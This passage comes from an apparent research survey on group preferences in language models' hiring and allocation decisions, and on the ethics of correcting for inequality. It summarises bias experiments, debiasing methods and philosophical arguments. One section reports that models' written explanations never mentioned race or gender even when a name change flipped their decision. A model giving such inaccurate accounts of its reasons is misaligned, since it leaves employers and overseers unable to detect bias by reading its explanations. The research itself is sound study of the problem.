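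Llama and Gemma, by contrast, favoured the North regardless of incomes. AlDahoul and colleagues cannot tell whether size, training data or weaker post-training explains the difference, because the small models differ from the large ones in all three.

The experiment has important limits. National income is a poor guide to a particular professor's or student's circumstances, and few pairs of countries had similar incomes, so the equal-income figures depend on a fitted curve. The prompt also told the models to analyse both people and avoid an arbitrary choice, which may have encouraged them to look for signs of need. In a pilot where the models saw one request at a time, they approved every request. In the main experiment, Claude refused to choose in 3.3% of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination.

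### Sharing when no group is named

A model with a general concern for the worse off should also show it towards recipients with no race, sex or nationality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 anonymous recipients of differing ability. The tasks stood for opportunities to work, and a recipient's welfare rose with the number it received. Giving every task to the most able recipients produced the most correct answers for the cost, but left the others with nothing.

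The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one recipient gets everything. The fairness score is 1 minus this coefficient. The models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, roughly what they would score by sharing all the tasks evenly among six of the 12 recipients (0.5). Assigning tasks at random scored 0.82, and giving each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 0.96.

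Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models put output ahead of equality. But the models were not very good at maximising output. A simple rule that favoured the most productive recipients reached an efficiency of 122, compared with 35 to 69 for the models. On the benchmark's combined score, which multiplies fairness by efficiency, random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. Some of the inequality may therefore reflect poor judgement about whom to pick. The recipients were small language models, and nothing in the task described them as needing anything.

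Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared four older models with people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study. The task was to divide a few items fairly among people who valued them differently. In one of the examples the researchers wrote themselves, two people share three items, and the possible divisions include these:

| Division | Value to each person | Total | Sum of square roots |
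|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal, with one item left over | 35 and 35 | 70 | 11.8 |
| Best for whoever gets less | 45 and 65 | 110 | 14.8 |
| Highest total | 80 and 40 | 120 | 15.3 |

The division with the highest total scores best under the square-root formula here, because the better-off person's extra gain is large enough to outweigh the small loss to the other. So a model that picks that division may still be giving some priority to the worse off. Prioritarianism also doesn't support throwing away an item to make people equal.

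Another question, in which three people share three items and 5 units of money, is a better test. Giving each person a suitable item produces values of 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. This division is equal, gives the worst off as much as possible, and is the best under the square-root formula. In the human study, 55.1% of people proposed it. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

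The models may have failed partly because the equal division was hard to find. Hosseini and Khanna found that they gave out items one at a time to whoever valued each most, and made errors when comparing the results. When GPT-4o could choose from a list of divisions, it picked the equal one more than 60% of the time on every question, including this one. Claude also usually picked the equal division from a list, but Gemini and Llama almost never did.

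*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these experiments and includes GPT-5.6 Terra. It gave models and 150 people the role of someone receiving a share, such as a pirate dividing treasure, and asked whether the share was acceptable or they wanted to swap. The models were generally stricter than the people about what counted as a fair share. When a swap would benefit both sides, every model took it more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. Some people also made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, but most models never did.

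The models showed what looked like a lack of concern for others while playing a participant with something to lose. They might behave differently as impartial judges. Han and colleagues also left need, merit and past disadvantage out of the study, so it cannot test whether models give priority to the worse off.

### How far the word "prioritarian" fits

The large models' choices between countries come closest to favouring the worse off, since the preference followed income and mostly vanished when incomes were equal. But giving everyone's welfare equal weight could also lead to these choices. A researcher in Rwanda is less likely than one in Sweden to have a library that subscribes to expensive journals, so a free article would probably help the researcher in Rwanda more. The preference was strongest for paywalled articles and weakest for CVs, where a requester's poverty matters less, although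 only the CV prompt gave a reason for the request. To separate priority for the worse off from equal concern for everyone, an experimenter would have to offer both people an equally large benefit, which AlDahoul and colleagues did not do.

The word fits less well in other settings. Models gave much less to people whose need stemmed from their own choices, and on average the assistants in Wang, Shen and Thaler's experiment penalised disabled candidates, who are often worse off than their rivals. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examined how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok would divide social budgets in Spain and Germany, and found that their priorities resembled those of public debate. Housing and youth unemployment, which get a lot of attention, did well compared with pensions and routine health spending. A model that learned its priorities from public debate would help the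 worse off mainly when people often write about them as disadvantaged.

Nobody has shown that models' racial and gender preferences in hiring depend on how well off the applicants are. An experiment could test this for race by giving equally qualified Black and white applicants clearly stated wealthy or poor backgrounds. If a model still chose wealthy Black applicants over poor white ones, it could not be doing so because it favours the worse off.

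## Ways to remove a group preference in either direction

An employer who wants a model to treat applicants equally has to remove its group preference, whatever caused it. The options are to hide the applicant's group, tell the model to ignore it, change the training, or alter the model's internal activity while it processes the application. Any employer can try the first two, but the others require access to the model's weights.

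### Hiding names and other signals

The simplest remedy is to delete the name from the résumé. When Hoffstedde and colleagues did this in their Japanese audit, the advantage for women almost disappeared. Deletion takes very little effort and works against a preference in either direction, as long as nothing else in the résumé identifies the applicant's group.

Other details in a résumé often reveal a candidate's group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that signalled four ethnicities and two genders only through details such as languages, volunteering and hobbies. The 18 models they tested could usually identify both ethnicity and gender. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. The models favoured résumés with signs of Chinese or white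 men, so the remaining preference was for advantaged groups. Asking for an explanation sometimes made this preference stronger.

In part of their study, Tan and colleagues had models choose between two résumés, a format that can falsely suggest bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 paired comparisons by nine open models, in which one group appeared to be selected only 39% as often as another because of the forced-choice format and the order of the résumés, not bias. Tan and colleagues also had models score résumés, which avoids some of this problem.

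Deleting every possible signal of a candidate's group would also remove real qualifications, such as a second language or a degree. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The universities were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and in the same cities. Models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A university signals more than race, but the preference shrank when the researchers neutralised race inside the models, so race was probably part of the cause.

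### Telling the model not to discriminate

In their main experiment, Karvonen and Marks tested whether instructions could remove a preference. They put Black, white, male and female names on 111 real information technology résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles. One, which they took from Tamkin and colleagues, explicitly ruled out both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups.

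The instructions seemed to work in simple prompts, where racial gaps in four open models were below about 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

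The gap disappeared when these three commercial models wrote brief reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) Gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller.

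The phrases on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds don't seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases. The gaps also favoured the same groups with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas. The phrases were worth testing because Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that inclusive job advertisements raised minority candidates' scores.

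A change in the pass rate may explain some of the effect. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple prompts and 40% in the realistic ones, while Gemma 3 12B's rate fell from 86% to 54%. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are near the cut-off, so the simple prompts may have hidden an existing preference. Every condition in the experiment also included an anti-bias instruction, so the results cannot show whether these instructions reduced the gaps in the realistic prompts.

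An employer could not have found the problem by reading the models' explanations. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender, even in conditions with a significant gap. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 résumés where changing the name had changed the decision, and again found no mention of either. In one case, the model's stated reasons for accepting "Tamika Williams" were that her government experience was transferable and that her 20 years in the field made her worth interviewing. It rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", giving as one reason that his experience was mostly in government.

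The experiment used résumés from one field, gave no detailed job descriptions, and tested models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better. Gao and colleagues found no racial gap in GPT-5.4-mini, but their prompts did not include a top-10% rule.

### Asking the question the other way round

More elaborate prompts can make a model's answers more consistent. A model may reject the claim that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for this kind of inconsistency, using positive and negative wordings of the same questions. In the Bias Benchmark for QA, stereotyping was about twice as strong under negative wording. In yes-or-no decisions about people, the wording could reverse which group a model preferred. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men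 when "yes" was the good outcome, but favoured men over non-binary people by about as much when "no" was the good outcome.

The DeFrame method has the model answer the question, rewrite the question with the opposite wording, draft a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. This reduced the average bias score on the benchmark by 93% and the difference between wordings by 92%. Simpler anti-bias prompts also reduced bias on the benchmark, but sometimes increased it on the yes-or-no decisions.

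The full method calls the model four times for each question instead of once. Much of the benefit may come from having the model answer twice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias score for disability was 7.0 without a remedy, 1.5 when the model only revised its answer, and 0.2 with the full method. The full method had a clearer advantage in consistency between wordings. Lim and colleagues did not test it on résumés with company details, where the simpler instructions failed.

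### Balancing the training

Changing the training could remove a preference at its source, but only if the new examples discourage favouring either group. In the worked example of one-sided comparisons, a reward model overshot because raters never judged answers that favoured a minority candidate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a real overshoot of this kind, though in writing style. The researchers gave reward models extra comparisons in which the better answer always lacked a fault such as flattery. The original models already favoured flattery less than people did, and the extra training moved them further from human judgement, raising their calibration error for flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%.

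Another approach limits group differences in the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty when the reward model predicts people's preferences with more confidence for one group than another. On questions with missing information, the penalty reduced the stereotype score of Gemma 2 2B from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the definition of fairness, and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Two other small models also improved.

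The experiments used these reward models to choose among answers, not to train an assistant. Choi and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that an assistant trained on the fairer reward model will be at least as fair as one trained on the ordinary one, apart from a small error. But their definition of fairness may not prevent an inverted preference. If raters consistently favoured one group, a reward model could predict their choices equally well for every group and still pass their preference on to the assistant.

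In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a model directly on mirrored prompts. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. In 1,737 of these pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, the difference should not affect the answer. They fine-tuned a small Qwen base model on conversations that mentioned no people, then used reinforcement learning with a public reward model.

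The ordinary training method compared 16 answers to the same prompt, but never compared answers for a Black user with those for a white user. The reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. This bonus didn't affect training, because every answer to a given prompt received it. But answers also scored slightly higher with the prompt they were written for than with the other group's prompt, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Training therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to each group. The model became more helpful, but its answers to the two groups differed more than before.

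The researchers tried four ways of linking the paired prompts:

- penalising different next-word probabilities
- averaging each answer's score under both prompts
- penalising a difference between the two groups' average scores
- penalising the same difference after swapping the group words in the answers and scoring both sets under one prompt

All four methods slowed the growth of the gap, but none kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. Matching next-word probabilities worked well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on written advice. When two users asked how to save money, the model trained this way told both that race did not determine their success, but it also referred the Black user to Black-led banks, churches and mentors. Swapping the group words produced the best written answers, and most of their remaining faults were unnecessary comments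 or disclaimers.

Each training run took about 30 hours on three large graphics processors, for a model with only 4 billion parameters. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that employers who use a commercial model through its public interface cannot retrain it. None of these experiments added the comparison missing from the worked example, in which raters reject an answer that favours a minority candidate. Kumar and colleagues came closest when they attached group labels to answers at random.

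### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. It assumes that the model represents race roughly as a position along one direction in those numbers, and gender along another. For race, the edit has four steps at each layer:

1. Run the model on Tamkin and colleagues' invented decision scenarios, and average the activations separately for Black and white people. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
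2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = (m₁·u + m₂·u) / 2.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, shift each activation v to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

If the two groups' averages lie at 2 and 6 along the direction, the midpoint is 4. The edit moves activations at 3 and 5 to 4, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. The researchers apply the edit to every token, for race and gender together.

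The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It worked with different companies and with the top-10% rule. It also worked when a university was the only clue to race, even though the direction came from short invented scenarios. Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that removed only about half the bias in two small models and carried over poorly to new prompts.

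The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the share of candidates the model accepted in the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
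| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The edit reduced general ability by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the simple prompts, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic prompts mainly to removing bias, but this cannot fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising white candidates to the Black candidates' rate would add 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 6. The model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, more than the combined 12, so the edit seems to have made it more lenient in general.

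Outsiders cannot apply the edit to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because it requires access to the models' activations. It also covers only two races and two genders. A cruder version that moved activations to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit could also increase covert bias, because Sun and colleagues found that a model that is less aware of race can show more of it. Karvonen and Marks did not test the edited models on dialect or word associations.

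### When a model should notice the difference

All these remedies can go wrong when a person's group is relevant to the answer. American law, for example, has applied the military draft to men but not women. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise such cases. Half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. Four of the eight question sets are about facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict a job to Reform Jews. The other four are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

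The benchmark has two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction between groups on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the same number plus the number of times the model wrongly distinguished between groups it should have treated alike. For example, a model that picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 that don't, would score 0.6 on difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75, on contextual awareness.

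Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness tests, where 1 is perfect, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers gave three of the larger models four anti-bias prompts, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some answers changed from right to wrong. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after being told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged distinctions also led models to distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

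Wang, Phan and colleagues tested finished models and anti-bias prompts. They did not compare models before and after fairness training, so their results cannot show that such training caused the low scores. The questions about values also treat disputed answers as correct. In one set, the correct answer is to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, so someone who believes in equal treatment would fail it. The factual questions are better evidence of a mistake, but none of them cover medicine, where ignoring sex or ancestry could do direct harm.

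Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They had ten models first decide whether the situation called for a distinction and then answer. This produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the first step was badly calibrated. Llama 3 8B called for a distinction in at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, when the correct figure was 50%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models distinguishing between groups in almost every question. In two of the four sets, giving the models the correct answer to the first step made little difference to their final answers.

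A model that tends to answer that groups should be treated alike can still favour one group in its decisions. GPT-4o scored poorly on a benchmark of difference awareness, yet it favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts. The benchmark's questions are directly about groups, whereas race appears in a résumé only in passing, if at all.

Demir and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model when to ignore a person's group and when to use it. They added 379 pairs in which the group should change the answer, including some health questions, and applied their remedies only to the pairs in which it should not. With the remedies, written answers that needed to mention the group stayed about as good as they were before reinforcement learning, whereas ordinary training made them worse. But the word-swapping method scored below ordinary training on Wang, Phan and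 colleagues' questions that call for a distinction. In yes-or-no decisions about people, its gap between groups was no longer smaller than with ordinary training.

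## Should an AI correct for inequality or treat everyone alike?

Removing a model's group preference makes sense only if equal treatment is the right aim. Philosophers and judges have argued about this since the early 1970s, when the US government told universities to set goals for hiring women and minorities, and critics asked whether meeting those goals would require preferential hiring. Some of the arguments also apply to a language model that favours Black applicants. Others assume that an institution adopted the preference deliberately, but a model's preference may be unintended.

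### Making up for past wrongs

In *Preferential Hiring* (1973), the classic defence of the compensatory view, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that universities may prefer women and Black candidates to make up for having excluded them. Thomson's main case is a choice between equally qualified candidates, which many résumé audits also give a model. Thomson accepted that a white man who loses out has a claim to equal consideration, but argued that the debt to people who were excluded can outweigh it.

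Nagel (1973), in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination*, defended preferences for disadvantaged groups, arguing that justice does not require them but that they are not seriously unjust, because the system they depart from is already unjust. If society has no good justification for tying such large rewards to credentials, an applicant with slightly better credentials has no strong claim to the job as a matter of justice.

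According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, critics replied that preferences compensate the wrong people and also burden the wrong people. They argued that the women and Black candidates who benefit have good educational credentials, so they are probably among those least harmed by past wrongs, and that the young white men who lose out are among those least responsible for those wrongs.

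Thomson answered that discrimination also harms people who never lost a job to it, for instance by undermining their confidence. Mary Anne Warren added in 1977 that men who lose out to a preference for women have probably benefited from sexism at other times, or will do so later, while the women who gain have probably suffered from it. George Sher had already identified the difficulty with this kind of argument, which is that the size of a preference meant to cancel unfair advantages should depend on each applicant's background, and a blanket preference for a group cannot do that.

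The groups that models favour only roughly match the groups that have been excluded in the past. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage for women grows with an occupation's wage, as we might expect if the advantage made up for women's exclusion from well-paid work. But employers have also discriminated against disabled people, and the same assistants penalise them. Post-training increases that penalty most in occupations where disabled workers are most common.

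### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians consider how people are doing now, regardless of who wronged whom. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, introduces the view with an example from Nagel. A parent with one disabled child and one healthy child can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is still more urgent to help the disabled child, though a large enough gain to the healthy child could outweigh this.

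Parfit thinks helping the worse-off child is more urgent because of that child's absolute level of welfare, not the gap between the two children. He compares the child to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else lives lower down. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to admit that blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, even if it did nothing for the blind. A prioritarian sees no improvement in this, and so avoids what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection.

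Removing a model's preferences can cause levelling down. When Karvonen and Marks edited Mistral's activations, its racial gap nearly disappeared, but it also accepted fewer candidates, so the edit seems to have closed the gap largely by rejecting more people. If so, a prioritarian would see no benefit in the extra rejections unless the interviews went to someone worse off. A defender of equal treatment would reply that applicants are entitled to the same standard even when nobody gains from it.

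The view is hard to apply, partly because Parfit gives no rate at which larger benefits to the better off outweigh smaller ones to the worse off. He says that we must use our judgement. It is also unclear who counts as worse off. In one of Parfit's examples, a fund can either slightly relieve a painful illness that affects some rich people or pay for seaside holidays for the poor. The rich patients have the more urgent need, but the poor have worse lives overall. Software that decides which patients to treat first would need a rule for such cases.

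Robert Nozick raised a more basic objection, that people already have claims to most goods, so those goods are not available for someone else to distribute. Parfit sets this aside by considering only cases in which nobody deserves or is entitled to more than anyone else. This assumption fits an emergency fund better than a job, which many people think should go to whoever has earned it.

### The claim to be judged as an individual

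Cohen (2003), in *Race Preference Is Morally Wrong*, argues that people are equals regardless of race, sex, religion or national origin, so none of these can justify giving someone more or less. Cohen accepts that the state may give extra help to the poor, the elderly or the disabled, because poverty, age and disability can affect what people need, but holds that skin colour never does.

Cohen agrees that victims of discrimination deserve redress for their injury, but not for their colour. He argues that a racial preference gives too much to some people, such as the daughter of a Black doctor, and nothing to others, such as a white student who succeeded despite terrible schools. The University of Texas once justified its preference for Black applicants as a remedy for poor public schools in Texas, yet it gave the same preference to Black applicants from private schools and from abroad.

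Suppose 100 Black and 500 white people apply for a job, and half of the Black applicants and a fifth of the white applicants grew up poor. Favouring Black applicants to remedy poverty would help 50 people who did not grow up poor and miss 100 who did. Favouring applicants based on family income would avoid both mistakes.

Racial discrimination can also harm people who are not poor. When Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers matching résumés, the ones with distinctively Black names got fewer callbacks. Family wealth could not have protected those applicants, and the daughter of a Black doctor may face the same penalty. Race is therefore a fairly good guide to who is disadvantaged by racial discrimination in hiring. But a correction justified in this way should be about as large as the penalty and should end when the penalty does.

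The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also disputes Cohen's claim that race is irrelevant. Age and disability matter to public policy because society has chosen goals, such as preventing poverty in old age, that make them relevant. If a country wants its institutions to stop being almost entirely white, race becomes relevant too. Cohen would have to show why a burden assigned by race always violates someone's dignity when a similar burden assigned by income does not.

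Another argument for equal treatment is that jobs should go to the most competent applicants. This argument has little force when two applicants are equally qualified, and Philips, a philosopher at Portland State University, describes several ways to give a preference without ever hiring someone less qualified. But language models do more than break ties. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, being a woman or Black could make up for several months less education, so some men and white candidates with slightly better records will lose out.

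Defenders of correction question whether a better record shows greater merit. James Rachels argued in 1978 that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they did not face the same obstacles. Alan Goldman thought employers should normally hire the most competent person. But applying that rule strictly can compound injustice when people have had unequal opportunities, so he accepted temporary exceptions that would make later competition fairer.

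### When are two applicants alike?

Both sides can accept that similar people should receive similar treatment and still disagree about who is similar. A mathematical version of this rule comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), a paper that Tamkin and colleagues cite when they raise the question of affirmative action for AI. Dwork and colleagues require a measure of the distance between any two people for the task at hand. The difference in how a system treats two people must be no greater than the distance between them:

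difference in treatment(x, y) ≤ distance(x, y)

If a rule limits the difference between two applicants' interview chances to the distance between them, and a 10-point difference in test scores counts as a distance of 0.1, the chances of applicants who score 70 and 80 may differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the test understates the ability of students from bad schools by 10 points, and only the applicant with 70 went to such a school, the true distance is zero and the rule requires equal chances. This treats the two applicants alike by a better measure, though it looks like a preference to anyone who compares raw scores.

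Sometimes an institution wants to select two groups at equal rates even though they differ on the best available measure. For these cases, Dwork and colleagues propose a form of affirmative action that pairs members of one group with members of the other, keeping the pairs as similar as possible overall, and treats both people in a pair alike. The original rule still holds within each group, so a minority candidate cannot have a much lower chance of selection than a weaker candidate from the same group. But the rule no longer holds between groups, so two people with the same score but different races may have different chances.

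The basic rule allows a preference between two identical résumés only if the measure of distance accounts for obstacles that the résumés do not show. Dwork and colleagues wanted that measure to be public and open to debate. A preference that a model picks up in training has no stated measure, so nobody can check whether it adjusts for real obstacles or departs from equal treatment.

### Two readings of equality

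American constitutional lawyers have a similar dispute over the clause that promises everyone the equal protection of the laws. *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization* (Siegel, 2011) describes the usual division between lawyers who think equality protects individuals, so the state should not sort people by race (the anticlassification reading), and those who think it concerns the standing of groups, so the state should not keep some groups beneath others (the antisubordination reading). Racially segregated schools were wrong on both readings, because they classified children by race and treated Black children as inferior.

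The legal scholar Owen Fiss gave the antisubordination reading its best-known form in a 1976 article, *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause*. *Second Redemption, Third Reconstruction* summarises his principle as a ban on laws that harm the status of disadvantaged groups. In a later essay, *The Accumulation of Disadvantages*, Fiss describes how such groups have worse schools, have fewer jobs open to them, and live together in the oldest housing with poor public services, all at the same time. A rule that covers only a single hiring decision doesn't account for how these disadvantages reinforce each other.

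On the antisubordination reading, a model that favours white names is worse than one that favours Black names by the same amount, because the first adds to an existing hierarchy and the second slightly reduces it. The most serious faults in today's models would be the penalties for disabled candidates and for speakers of African American English. On the anticlassification reading, favouring either set of names is equally wrong, because both treat people differently by race.

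Two Supreme Court justices disagreed on this question in 1978, after a medical school reserved 16 of its 100 places for minorities and rejected a white applicant, Allan Bakke. Justice Powell could find no principled way to distinguish good racial classifications from bad ones, and thought judges who tried would be making political decisions. Justice Brennan answered that the segregation laws were wrong because they marked Black people as inferior, which the school's policy did not do to Bakke.

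Brennan's distinction requires someone to decide which groups count as subordinated. In a response to Fiss in Boston Review, one critic argues that this cannot be the starting point. Fiss wants equal treatment for immigrants, but saying that unequal treatment would make them outcasts does not explain why they were entitled to equal treatment. The critic thinks the ordinary principle against discrimination, which Fiss had set aside, explains it. The problem is harder for language models used around the world, because the groups with low status differ from country to country.

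### Choosing a rule without knowing who benefits

Whether people support correcting for inequality may depend on whether they expect to gain from it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed imagining that we choose society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing our own position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) used this idea in experiments about an AI assistant, with 2,508 online participants across five studies, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*.

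Each participant harvested trees in a group of four and could earn a bonus that grew with their own harvest. The other three members were computer programs, though participants in most of the studies believed they were people. The researchers randomly assigned fields, some with many trees and some with few. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. It could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players, or as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the densest fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs and others chose afterwards.

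| Study | What was different | Odds of choosing to help the worst off, behind the veil compared with not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | More participants | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Played as a live video game | 2.2 times |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | Rules called "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

Gabriel and McKee (2023) report in *How can we build human values into AI?* that almost three quarters of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. In the second study, the researchers later offered some participants a new field where their original rule would no longer help them. Among those who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

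Self-protection does not seem to explain the result. In the first study, participants' attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their political views accounted for even less. Whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51%. But they wrote these explanations after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

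The veil no longer made a clear difference in the fifth study, where participants saw charts of what each rule would do but no description calling anyone "disadvantaged". Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a verbal description to reason about the morality of a rule. The word "disadvantaged" may also have encouraged people to choose the rule favouring that group.

The experiment is better evidence for giving priority to the worse off than for favouring particular groups. Everyone could see who had the poor fields, so nobody had to guess who was disadvantaged from race or sex. Luck alone decided who got them, so nobody had earned a better one. Participants could choose between only two rules, and neither was to help everyone equally. The researchers suggest testing that option, as well as mixed rules that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total. They recruited people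 living in Britain for the first two studies, and call for comparisons across cultures.

Even Rawls did not apply his priority for the worst off directly to hiring. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that his theory first requires positions to be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, and only then requires the remaining inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. Rawls's veil of ignorance can also support equal treatment. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* takes it as inspiration for hiding information from decision-makers, so that a recruiter, for example, would not know an applicant's race.

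### Does a model's preference cancel out human bias?

A practical argument for correction is that models rarely decide alone. If human recruiters will later penalise Black applicants, a model that slightly favours them might make the whole process fairer. Wang and colleagues' figures can be used to test this. On average across models, the assistants selected Black candidates at 1.09 times the rate of otherwise identical white candidates, compared with 0.68 times for human employers in past experiments.

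Suppose that 1,000 white and 1,000 equally qualified Black people apply. The model passes 200 white and 218 Black applicants on to human recruiters, a ratio of 1.09. The recruiters call back 25% of those white applicants and 17% of those Black applicants, a ratio of 0.68. White applicants therefore get 50 callbacks and Black applicants about 37, a ratio of 0.74. (Wang and colleagues' unrounded figures give 0.75.) Black applicants would have got 34 callbacks with a neutral model, so the model's preference closes about a fifth of the gap in callbacks.

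| Comparison | Model alone | Humans alone | Model, then humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black vs white | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Women vs men | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Disabled vs non-disabled | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The argument works for race, at least in direction, but fails for women and disabled applicants. Human employers already slightly favour women on average, so the model widens that advantage. The model and human recruiters both penalise disabled applicants, who fare worse under the two combined than under human recruiters alone.

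The result for race depends heavily on which human employers we assume. If employers select Black applicants at 0.68 times the white rate, a model would have to select them at nearly 1.5 times the white rate to cancel the gap. In the large American experiment by Kline and colleagues, the employers' ratio was about 0.92, so a model with a ratio of 1.09 would, on average, cancel the gap almost exactly. But a minority of companies accounted for much of the discrimination, so the same model would leave a gap at those companies and create one in favour of Black applicants at companies that treat applicants equally.

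The calculation also assumes that human recruiters would be as biased when judging the model's shortlist as when judging all the applications. That may be wrong, because the human figures come from correspondence audits, which measure bias in callbacks, the stage the model now handles. If recruiters interview only the people it selects, we need to know how biased interviewers are, which these audits do not measure.

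If the model replaces human screening and no biased stage follows, its preference offsets no later penalty, and the ratio for Black applicants stays at 1.09. A defender of correction could still argue that it makes up for earlier disadvantages, such as worse schools, but would need evidence about those disadvantages to decide how large the correction should be. An employer might also use models at several stages. If three stages each favoured women by a ratio of 1.13, the combined ratio would be 1.44, even though nobody had considered the overall preference.

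### The same preference at many employers

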